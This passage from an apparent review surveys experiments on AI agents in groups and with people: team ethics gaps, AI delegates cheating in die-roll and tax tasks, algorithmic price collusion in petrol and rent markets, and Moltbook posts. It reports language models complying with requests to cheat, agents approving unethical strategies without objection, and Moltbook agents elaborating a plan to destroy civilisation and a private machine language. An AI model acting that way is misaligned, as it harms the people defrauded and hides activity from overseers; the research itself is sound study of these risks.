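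The published results don't show whether agents kept quiet about their own facts or mentioned them and then gave way to the others. Only giving way is conformity in the usual sense. The remedies also differ, since a form on which every agent must list what it knows would fix silence but wouldn't stop agents from giving way. Either failure would be serious in a team where only one agent has noticed that a plan will hurt somebody.

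In a separate test, Anthropic gave an agent reports from four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody had warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but it could catch the liar by comparing reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at around 85 per cent correct, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. These agents needed to trust less, whereas the agents in the hidden-profile groups needed to listen more to a single member. Anthropic points out that just making agents more or less trusting overall would fix one problem but worsen the other.

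### Dividing the work

In a hidden profile experiment, the experimenter gives different facts to different members of a group. Dividing up work has a similar effect on a team, because each member sees only its own part of the job. Shen and colleagues found that, averaged over their 12 tasks, teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 met business goals better than single agents did but met ethical standards less well. They then repeated the comparison with the newer Opus 4.5. The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's, on scales from 0 to 1.

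| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten consulting tasks | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| News feed | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams on the consulting and sepsis tasks. On the news feed, where misinformation attracts more views, it improved both by the same amount, so the gap remained. Better training of the individual agent can therefore carry over to the team, but an operator can't rely on it. The gap was wide again with Mythos Preview in the later sepsis study, so it doesn't keep closing as models improve.

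OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap in ethics between agents working alone and in teams, but this is weak evidence that teamwork does no harm. GPT-4.1 already scored badly on ethics when it worked alone, so a team had little room to do worse. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, which made their teams a poor test of how communication affects behaviour.

Shen and colleagues partly blame diffusion of responsibility. They inferred this from transcripts and didn't run an experiment that varied responsibility while keeping everything else the same. Some of what they saw fits this explanation well. In the consulting teams, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents that only searched the web or projected finances did not. In one news-feed run, an agent devised a test that favoured as much misinformation as possible and asked another agent to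 approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced program itself, but approved the test without mentioning the conflict.

Other results fit the theory less well. If members took less responsibility as a team grew, large teams should do noticeably worse than small ones. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting teams with between 3 and 16 members and found that the gap didn't depend strongly on how they were organised. Perhaps three members are enough for each to rely on the others, but the result doesn't support the theory.

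Some agents also took responsibility but had no effect, because their colleagues ignored their emails about ethics and then excluded them. Telling every agent that it is responsible wouldn't fix this, because the problem was that the others didn't listen.

Teams may also do worse because they search more widely. On the sepsis task, single agents mostly used one simple method, while teams tried a greater variety of methods. Beale and colleagues' argument implies that a wider search is more likely to end on an unethical strategy if such strategies are rewarded. This would happen even if every member acted as if fully responsible for its own part.

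The best evidence for diffusion of responsibility comes from the later sepsis study, where putting one member in charge of safety and writing a safety specification closed the gap. But with that remedy the coders also knew what to protect and an objector had some power, so it would have helped under any of these explanations except, perhaps, the wider search. Diffusion probably explains the careless approvals, but it doesn't explain the whole gap.

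### A law that groups did not follow

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) tested a formula for how much company and rewards change agents' conduct. Qian pre-registered the test, publishing the predictions and pass marks before collecting the data.

Twenty agents on Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly choose one of 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. The designer wants them at 0 and pays a bonus, γ, to any agent there. A competing reward draws them away, rising by *g* for each step up to a peak of 12*g* at position 12. Agents also earn a little for standing with their neighbours. Misalignment is the group's average distance from 0, so it measures disobedience to the designer and has no ethical content of its own. The formula predicts that

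misalignment ∝ *Vg* / γ,

where *V* is the variance of the agents' positions. For a given spread, doubling the bonus should halve the misalignment, so that a little more control always buys a little more obedience.

Qian ran eight groups at each of nine settings. The table shows their average distance from 0.

| Bonus at position 0 | Peak reward of 3 | Peak reward of 8.4 | Peak reward of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
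| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |

Every agent in every group went to 0 when the bonus was larger than the peak reward, and almost every group gathered near 12 when it was smaller. When the two values were close, the outcome could depend on chance. With a bonus of 6 and a peak of 8.4, seven groups ended near the reward and one ended almost exactly where the designer wanted it.

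The formula applies only while agents remain spread out, and these agents bunched together. Qian had required a variance of at least 5.31, but the highest in any of the 72 runs was 4.85, so under the rules set in advance, the test could neither confirm nor refute the formula. Two earlier attempts with a much smaller model were also inconclusive, in one case because the agents scattered at random and ignored the rewards. In *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026), the companion work that sets out the theory, Qian now treats the formula as a piece of mathematics until somebody finds a population that stays spread out.

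Qian suggests that interventions on such groups either flip them or do nothing, so slightly more oversight may not improve safety. The groups did jump suddenly, but the agents' influence on each other may have had little to do with it. One position paid more than the other, so an agent that could compare the two rewards would choose it even when alone. A further comparison, which Qian labels exploratory, has a similar weakness. Raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 changed nothing, while lowering *g* from 0.7 to 0.2 brought all eight groups to 0. Both changes were of 0.5, but lowering *g* cut the peak reward by 6 points, so its greater effect isn't surprising.

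The same study included a betting market, where most of the predictions held. Agents received clues of different quality about an outcome and bet against each other for 40 rounds. In all five markets, the agent with the best clues ended up with at least 99.9 per cent of the money.

One prediction about the markets failed. Qian expected two agents with the same model and identical clues to finish with a wealth gap of no more than 10 per cent in at least four of the five markets. This held in two markets, failed in two and couldn't be scored in the fifth. The agents tended to bet everything they had, so a single chance difference in their bets could leave one of them with nothing and no way to recover.

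## Experiments with people and machines together

Most of the experiments so far left people out or replaced them with simulated buyers and voters. Agents will often work among real people, whose behaviour also depends on those around them. A machine can influence a person's ethical conduct as a *role model* whose behaviour the person copies, an *adviser* that recommends an act, a *partner* that shares the results, or a *delegate* that carries out the person's instructions. Role models and advisers may change what people think is acceptable, while partners and delegates can make it easier to do what people already think is wrong.

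### Examples and advice

There is little evidence that adults behave unethically because they see machines do so. People often break rules when they see others breaking them, but adults seem less ready to conform to machines than to other people. But the experiments that found this dealt with matters that had no moral content, and children may be easier to influence. People may also copy a machine without realising it, as a trader might by imitating a manipulative strategy without knowing that a program is using it.

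Advice is a greater concern. In a large experiment that measured behaviour, unethical advice from AI made people as willing to break rules for profit as unethical advice from humans did, even though people often say they dislike taking advice from algorithms. An AI adviser may therefore be no more corrupting than a human one, but it can advise millions of people at once.

### Ten rolls of a die

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. They used the *die-roll task*, a common test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned 1 cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. The 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves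 or used one of three ways to instruct a simple program to report for them.

| Who reports | What the participant does | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each roll | 95% |
| A program that follows rules | States which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A program that learns from examples | Picks a set of past reports that is honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | about 50% |
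| A program that pursues a goal | Sets a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The researchers repeated the experiment with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever method they had to use, and those who did were about as honest as people who had no choice. They should have been less honest if delegation had mainly attracted people who already meant to cheat.

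Part of the difference between the methods could come from the number of dishonest options. Only one of the dial's seven positions counts as honest, so people who set it at random would appear honest about 14 per cent of the time, close to the actual result. But people weren't choosing at random, because at least a third of those who cheated with the dial chose maximum profit, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. If they had picked a dishonest position at random, one in six would have done so. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the totals reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

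### Asking for profit without asking for a lie

Köbis and colleagues argue that cheating has a *moral cost*, the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest or having others see it. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial to "maximize profit" leaves the lying to the program and can later tell themselves they only asked to earn more. A shopkeeper who told a pricing agent to maximise long-run profit could feel just as blameless if the agent colluded. The shopkeeper would have a better excuse, though, because a shop can increase its profits honestly, while the only way to earn more in the die-roll task is to lie.

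This explanation fits what people chose, but there is no direct evidence that they felt blameless. The researchers asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern. It also doesn't explain the drop from 95 to 75 per cent among people who wrote rules, which the researchers hadn't expected, since these people had to state every lie. Perhaps letting a machine make the report makes people feel more distant from the lie, however explicit their instructions are.

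### Human and machine delegates

People can now instruct an agent in ordinary language, much as they would an employee. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for human and machine delegates in the die-roll task. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. Another 975 people then acted as delegates and earned a bonus for following their instructions.

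The researchers also ran a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, which was subject to a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, principals wanted human delegates to declare 85 per cent of the income and machines 83 per cent. The table shows how often delegates in each task carried out requests to cheat as much as possible.

| Task | Human delegates | GPT-4 |
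|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

People and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96 per cent of the time, so GPT-4 wasn't more obedient in general. In the die-roll task, about 15 principals in 100 asked for maximum cheating. At these rates, human delegates would carry out about 6 of those 15 requests and GPT-4 about 14. Replacing human delegates with machines can therefore more than double the number of cases of maximum cheating, even if principals stay as honest as before, because it removes the people who would have refused.

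In the die-roll task, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of requests to cheat, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. All three still mostly complied after a general reminder about honesty. They mostly refused only when the researchers ended the principal's instructions with a statement that they were "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". An operator would have to write a ban like this for every task, which means foreseeing every way to cheat.

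These language models date from 2023 and 2024. Current ones may refuse more often, though newer models didn't refuse reliably when Zeng and Rudzicz offered them secret advantages. The results for rules, examples and goals are less likely to become outdated, because they came from simple programs and concern what people ask for.

People can also delegate by choosing an agent whose record suits them. When Köbis and colleagues showed principals how possible agents had reported earlier die rolls, the principals preferred the dishonest agents, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. A company that sold only honest agents might therefore lose customers.

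Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it improved behaviour in a game where a group must raise enough money together or risk losing what its members have left. A selfish instruction can backfire in such a game, whereas cheating always pays in the die-roll task. Köbis and colleagues also found that 74 per cent of principals would rather do the task themselves in future, so keeping that option open might prevent some cheating.

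### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) studied how people treat machine partners that cooperate with them. In the *Trust game*, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth 2 cents. Participants knew whether their partner was a person or a machine, and the machines cooperated as often as people had in the same position.

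The table also covers four other games. The last column shows whether a player can earn more by letting down a partner who cooperates.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with a machine | Betrayal pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | No |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | Yes |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | Yes |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | No |
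| Reciprocity, last move | 43% | 22% | Yes |

People cooperated clearly less with machines than with humans only when they could gain by not cooperating. Mistrust doesn't explain this, because 79 per cent of second players in the Trust game expected a human partner to cooperate and 83 per cent expected a machine to. A desire to beat the machine doesn't explain it either, because few people betrayed machines in the Stag Hunt, where a player who betrays a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but earns 50 points instead of 100.

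In the Reciprocity game, people who exploited a kind machine also felt much less guilty than those who exploited a kind person. They may have been right not to feel guilty, since taking points from a program that has no use for them hurts nobody. But an agent usually acts for a person or organization, which bears the loss. In some of the later experiments, participants still exploited the machine in the Trust game after being told that it earned money for an institution. They might have hesitated more if the machine had represented a particular person, but Karpus and colleagues didn't test this.

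This habit may not be universal. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games in Japan and compared the results with the American ones. In the Trust game, 56 per cent of Japanese second players returned a machine's cooperation and 66 per cent returned a person's. This difference could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a weaker form of the habit in Japan. People who exploited a machine in either game reported average guilt of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 6.

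### Partners that can send messages

The machines in those games were silent and played each person only once. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, built a program called S# for games in which the same two players meet repeatedly. It chooses among a set of strategies, some of which offer a fair deal and punish a partner who breaks it. To narrow the choice, it keeps an *aspiration level*, α, which is the payoff per round that it treats as achievable, and normally considers only strategies that might reach it. After following a strategy for *m* rounds with an average payoff of *R*, it updates this level:

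α ← λ*ᵐ*α + (1 − λ*ᵐ*)*R*,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how slowly the level changes. Suppose α is 70, λ is 0.95 and a strategy earns 40 points a round for five rounds. The level falls to about 63, so the program may now consider a strategy that it had ruled out before. In this way, S# stays with an arrangement that pays well enough and tries others when it doesn't.

In the final study, 66 people played three games with each other and with S#. In some sessions, players could send messages from a fixed list before each round. The messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, both when two people played each other and when a person played S#. These two kinds of pair cooperated about equally often. Two copies of S# cooperated more often than either, because people sometimes broke their promises or abandoned an arrangement that was working. S#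 sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise.

The main limitation is that the researchers hid each partner's identity, and many participants couldn't tell S# from a person. Karpus and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which cooperation collapsed once people knew they were playing with a machine. They also cite an experiment by Whiting and colleagues in which a talking robot, openly a machine, cooperated with people more efficiently than people did with each other, although people still cooperated with it less. Openness may therefore be compatible with good results, but it seems to make people less cooperative.

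A designer could avoid this drawback by keeping the machine's identity secret, but that would deceive the people it was supposed to help. Karpus and colleagues also warn that people who can't tell whether a partner is human may start to exploit other people more. Removing the messages isn't a good option either. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* points out that without them, S# often fails to cooperate with people.

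### How people treat each other

Machines can also change how people behave towards each other. Shirado and Christakis (2017) studied this in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, using a colouring game with 4,000 people. In each game, 20 players each picked one of three colours and could see only their direct neighbours' colours. The group had five minutes to reach a state in which no two neighbours had the same colour, and earned more for finishing sooner.

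Groups often got stuck. A player with one green, one orange and one purple neighbour will clash with somebody whatever colour they choose. If everyone else is also making the best choice available, the group is in an equilibrium even though a full solution exists.

In some groups, the researchers replaced three people with simple programs that usually picked the colour with the fewest clashes but sometimes picked one at random. When these programs had the best-connected positions and made random choices 10 per cent of the time, 17 of 20 groups finished, compared with 20 of 30 all-human groups. The median time fell from 232 to 103 seconds. The random choices broke up some blockages directly. They also made well-connected people experiment more, which helped resolve clashes between people who had no link to a program.

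The other eight combinations of randomness and position had no clear benefit. An improvement as clear as the ninth combination's would happen by chance in about 1.5 per cent of comparisons, so with nine comparisons, luck is a real possibility. Luck seems less likely because a further 340 people finished in similar times even though they knew they were playing with programs.

Everyone in the colouring game wanted the same result, so nobody could gain at the others' expense. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) used a public goods game, where players can gain by letting others pay. Programs influenced which players were linked, and cooperation rose from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent, although it usually declines in such games.

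### Drivers who stop giving way

Assistance can also weaken good habits. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) reports an experiment in which 150 pairs of people drove small robotic cars towards each other by remote control on a single-lane road. Each driver earned up to 1.50 dollars a round for arriving quickly. A driver could let the other pass by leaving the road, which cut their own speed by 75 per cent. Some cars braked automatically before an obstacle, and others swerved automatically at the last moment.

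Suppose a driver earns 10 points for a clear run, loses 4 for swerving by hand and loses 3 for an automatic swerve. The table shows one driver's points.

| This driver | The other driver | No assistance | Automatic steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight | Goes straight | 0 (crash) | 7 |
| Goes straight | Swerves | 10 | 10 |
| Swerves | Goes straight | 6 | 6 |
| Swerves | Swerves | 6 | 6 |

Without assistance, drivers who take turns giving way average 8 points each. Automatic steering turns the encounter into a social dilemma in which going straight earns each driver more whatever the other does, but when both go straight they earn 7 each.

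The researchers let half the pairs send two messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you". The next table shows the share of rounds in which drivers gave way as part of taking turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Each figure covers 150 rounds, so 5.3 per cent is only 8 rounds. The loss of turn-taking is much clearer among drivers who could send messages. They took turns in 37 rounds without assistance and in none with automatic steering. In a further experiment, the researchers switched the automatic steering off halfway through, and it continued to affect how drivers treated each other.

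Automatic steering also reduced crashes, which happened in 10.7 per cent of rounds without assistance or messages. Most people would probably accept less courtesy for fewer crashes. Automatic braking, by contrast, made drivers more likely to give way but didn't significantly reduce crashes.

Shirado and colleagues suggest that a device's effect depends on whether it supports people's decisions or replaces them. The cars with both systems provide some evidence for this. Their automatic swerve was so slow that drivers did better to swerve by hand, which restored the incentive to take turns. Yet drivers with messages took turns much less often than those with braking alone, so the incentives don't explain the whole effect. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a later experiment,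 in which realism encouraged reciprocity but AI assistance led people to put themselves first.

### Losing money without noticing

Delegates can also harm people's interests even when nobody cheats. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings for them. Each employee had 100 dollars to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how to bargain. The agents then negotiated without consulting them.

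Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, while in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that the employees exchanged the goods afterwards. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars.

The weaker agents got worse deals. For the same item, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less than a Haiku buyer. The same buyer paid 65 dollars for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and 38 when Haiku did. These differences are large given the median price of 12 dollars. In the real market, people took part in between five and six deals each on average, so having the weaker agent would cost someone about 14 dollars.

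By these estimates, two Haiku agents would settle on almost the same price as two Opus agents, because the buyer's and seller's disadvantages nearly cancel out. People lose money when the other side has a better agent, so making every agent stronger wouldn't help unless it also narrowed the gap between them. Asking an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Anthropic says the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

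Employees didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. These averages could hide complaints, because deals that seemed unfair to buyers may have offset deals that seemed unfair to sellers. Satisfaction ratings don't cancel out this way, and they didn't differ clearly either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

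A deal can look fair to someone who doesn't know what a better agent would have got for the same item. Here, human judgement would have missed a loss that comparing prices revealed. A marketplace that relied on complaints to find unfair treatment might therefore not receive any.

### Small stakes and short sessions

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the die rolls, and a second player who betrayed a partner in the Trust game gained 60 cents. Larger sums would increase the temptation, but also the harm to the victim and perhaps the guilt. These experiments therefore can't show how often people would cheat for thousands of dollars. Still, other researchers have found that behaviour in the die-roll task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

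Participants also faced no punishment. A real taxpayer who tells an agent to hide income risks an audit, and the written instruction may become evidence. The chance of getting caught might deter people who cheated freely in the experiment, or they might learn to give vaguer instructions.

Longer contact with machines could change the results in either direction. People who play a game with a machine only once have no reputation to protect, but someone who meets the same delivery robot every morning might start to treat it better, or learn how much they can take advantage of it. The driving experiment lasted ten rounds, so it can't show whether drivers would become courteous again after a month without automatic steering.

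Project Deal used real belongings and lasted a week, but its participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents. They also made too few trades to notice a pattern. Someone who lost 2 or 3 dollars on every deal for a year might compare prices with a neighbour and discover the losses.

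## What has been observed in real markets and on open platforms

Pricing programs have set real petrol prices and rents for years, and in 2026 people connected huge numbers of language-model agents to public platforms. These systems run for longer than any of the experiments, with far more money at stake. But their owners chose whether to use the software, so if prices rise after they adopt it, a researcher has to rule out other causes, which is much easier with some records than with others.

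### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government office in real time, so that drivers can find cheap fuel. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these records to study what happened when stations began using pricing software, which became widely available in Germany in 2017.

Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the authors, explain the method in an article with the same title. For each station, a statistical test picked out the week of the sharpest change in each of four habits:

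- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to a rival's change
- how strongly its price responded to the cost of crude oil
- how strongly its price responded to local weather

A station counted as a user if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified. This is weak evidence on its own, because about a quarter would have qualified by chance if the changes had come in random weeks over three years. The timing is more convincing, since most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, just as the software arrived.

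Stations that choose the software may also differ from the rest, perhaps because they have better managers. The researchers therefore used the number of a brand's other stations that had adopted it as a sign of whether headquarters supported the software. Such support makes adoption cheaper for every station in the brand, regardless of a station's own circumstances. By this method, adoption raised a station's *margin*, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 15 per cent.

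The effect depended on what rivals did. The table gives results from an earlier draft of the study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021).

| Stations in the local market | Which ones adopt | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | That station | No clear change |
| Two | One of them | No change |
| Two | Both | Up 3.2 cents a litre, or 38% |

Where both stations adopted pricing algorithms, prices rose by about 4 cents a litre, which adds 2 euros to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. The published version of the study reports the same pattern in markets with two or three stations, where margins were almost 40 per cent higher if every station adopted them.

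The software seems to have raised margins by weakening competition rather than by forecasting demand better. Better forecasting should also have raised margins at stations without rivals, but their margins didn't rise, and their highest prices fell. When both stations in a market had adopted the software, each became more likely to match the other's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a rise. A station has little reason to cut its price if it expects its rival to match every cut, and the more expensive station did become less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

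Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. This delay would fit programs that slowly learned not to undercut each other, as the Q-learning sellers did in simulated markets. But most stations adopted in mid-2017 and the draft's data end in December 2018, so the researchers could usually observe only about six months of higher margins. Owners may also have needed a year to trust the software enough to leave it alone.

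Another doubt is that a brand's headquarters might pay for pricing software and also tell its stations to stop starting price wars. That instruction would raise margins only where a station had rivals, which is the pattern the researchers found, and comparing brands can't fully separate the two causes. Clark and Ershov also say they know of no direct evidence that any of the companies behaved anticompetitively. The study is therefore strong evidence that margins rose where every station adopted the software, but weaker evidence that the programs had learned to collude.

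The estimates also depend on how the researchers identified users. In the draft, they tracked a different set of three habits, flagged about 30 per cent of stations as users and estimated that margins rose by 9 per cent on average. But in both versions, margins rose only when all the stations in a small market adopted.

The government introduced the public price records to help drivers, but they also let each program track its rivals' prices perfectly. In March 2026, after the Iran war had pushed up fuel prices, the German economics ministry proposed limiting stations to one price rise a day (Siemroth, 2026). Under this rule, stations could still cut prices as often as they liked, so a program could match a rival's cut at once. Stations might also be more reluctant to try a cut, because they would have to wait to reverse it.

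### RealPage and American rents

In the petrol market, researchers could measure the rise in margins but couldn't see how rivals' software was connected. There is much more evidence about the connection for RealPage, the largest American supplier of software for setting apartment rents, but less about what it cost people.

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how landlords gave RealPage information that their competitors wouldn't normally see, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy. RealPage's software used this information to recommend rents to competing landlords. A landlord with ten empty flats might ordinarily cut the rent for fear that the building next door would do so first. If the software has data showing that the building next door is nearly full, it can recommend keeping the rent where it is.

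The government sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. It alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to share sensitive information and align their prices. According to the complaint, RealPage's software had rules called "guardrails" that overrode its normal calculations and tended to push rents up, and competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings that RealPage hosted.

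In November 2025, RealPage agreed to a settlement that treats recommending a rent and training the underlying models separately.

| Activity | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | The software may use only the owner's own data or public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | Private data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from a current lease |
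| Local detail | Current models can't distinguish areas smaller than a state |
| Automatic limits on rent changes | Each landlord sets its own, and they must restrict rises and cuts equally |

RealPage must also let landlords reject its recommendations and must accept a monitor for three years. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the settlement lasts seven years, or four if the government decides that oversight is no longer needed. Newsday reported that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. By July 2026, the court had entered its judgment, according to a filing by the Justice Department (2026).

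Renters had brought their own cases against RealPage and about 50 large landlords, and a federal court has approved the settlements in those cases as fair (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Other claims continue. A group of states wants to keep suing despite the federal deal (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*), and a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date for a similar case in the District of Columbia (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

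The 360 million dollars does not measure how much renters overpaid. Defendants settle partly to avoid the cost of a trial and the risk of losing it, and renters may accept less than they lost for the same reasons. The settlements also did not require a court to decide whether the software had raised rents. Comparing rents in buildings with and without the software would help, but the comparison would have the same problem as with petrol, because landlords who buy the software may also run their buildings differently.

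### Shared software and separate learning

Clark and Ershov compare cases like RealPage to a *hub-and-spoke* arrangement, in which competitors coordinate through a company that deals with all of them. The landlords are the spokes and the software supplier is the hub. Programs that learn separately have no hub, which matters a great deal legally because competition authorities usually look for communication between firms.

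| How rivals' prices are connected | What an investigator could find | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| One program pools their private data | Contracts, data transfers, meetings | The Justice Department treated this as an illegal agreement |
| Rivals use the same program, which sees only public prices | Contracts with the same supplier | Depends on whether anyone agreed to coordinate |
| Each rival's own program learns from public prices | The programs and the prices they set | Legal in most places, according to Clark and Ershov |

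California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, restricts *common pricing algorithms*, which it defines as those that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using or supplying one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing anyone into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. The law also makes it easier to sue, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action by the competitors.

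AB 325 is broader than the RealPage settlement in one respect, since its definition covers public data as well as private. But two petrol stations that each developed their own software wouldn't be using a common algorithm, even if their programs had learned to keep prices up together. Stations that rented the same program might be using a common algorithm, but renting it wouldn't be illegal by itself.

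The German study can't show which of these situations its stations were in, because the researchers couldn't see whose software each station used. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems, so some rivals may well have shared a program. Margins rose only after a year, but that doesn't settle the question, since a shared program may also need time to learn. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software in use. Drivers pay the same extra 2 euros either way, but a regulator can order a supplier to stop pooling data only where rivals share its program.

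### What agents post on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) reports that 2.6 million agents registered in its first weeks. No experiment comes close to this scale, but the posts don't include the instructions that produced them.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, collected threads they found alarming. In one, agents joined an invented religion called Crustafarianism and wrote doctrine for it. In another, an agent posted a plan for destroying human civilisation, and others added details while describing the discussion as academic or hypothetical. In a third, an agent proposed that machines replace English with a compact symbolic language among themselves, and others offered improvements.

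Wang and colleagues see these threads as signs that agents lose touch with facts and human values when nobody corrects them, but several have more ordinary explanations. Agents that join a joke religion may be playing along without believing anything false. When one agent posted what looked like a secret access key, the researchers classed the exchange as a collusion attack, though the replies told others not to use the key and recommended replacing it. Another agent answered a call to overthrow humanity by repeatedly complimenting its "insightful architecture", which is better evidence that the bot was badly built than that it was dangerous.

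The civilisation thread is harder to excuse, because agents should refuse to help with such a plan even as a joke. But Wang and colleagues chose their examples and didn't count how many threads were harmless or how often agents objected. Their examples show that such posts exist, but not how common they are.

It is also unclear how much of this the agents' owners asked for. Shapira and colleagues can trace one post to its origin because they ran the agent that wrote it, which they called Ash. Ash's owner had asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. In response, Ash published a long account on Moltbook confirming that it would refuse harmful requests "even from authority figures".

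Posting times might help show whether someone directly requested a post. OpenClaw, the software that ran Ash, prompts an agent every 30 minutes by default to check whether anything needs doing. Posts that appear at such regular intervals are probably less likely to have been directly requested. Even then, an owner might have chosen the topic days before or given the agent a rebellious personality.

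### Must safety erode in a closed society?

Wang and colleagues argue more generally that a society of agents cannot keep learning, stay isolated from people and remain safe all at once. In their model, the agents produce *N* pieces of text each round, and then every agent retrains to imitate those texts. *Isolation* means that no new information about human values enters after the start.

They define safety by comparing the agents' outputs with an ideal distribution, π\*, which gives each possible text the probability it should have by human standards. If *P* is the distribution the agents actually produce, the distance between them is

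*D* = Σ π\*(*z*) log [π\*(*z*) / *P*(*z*)],

where the sum covers every possible text *z*. The distance grows when agents seldom produce texts that people would want them to produce often.

The danger is that samples may miss rare but important behaviour, such as warning a user about an unusual drug interaction. If a behaviour has probability *p*, the chance that it never appears in *N* samples is (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*.

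| How often agents show the behaviour | Chance that 1,000 samples contain no example |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 0.004% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 90% |

When agents retrain on samples that contain no such warnings, nothing in the data reinforces giving them. The warnings may then become rarer, which makes them even more likely to be missing from the next round of samples.

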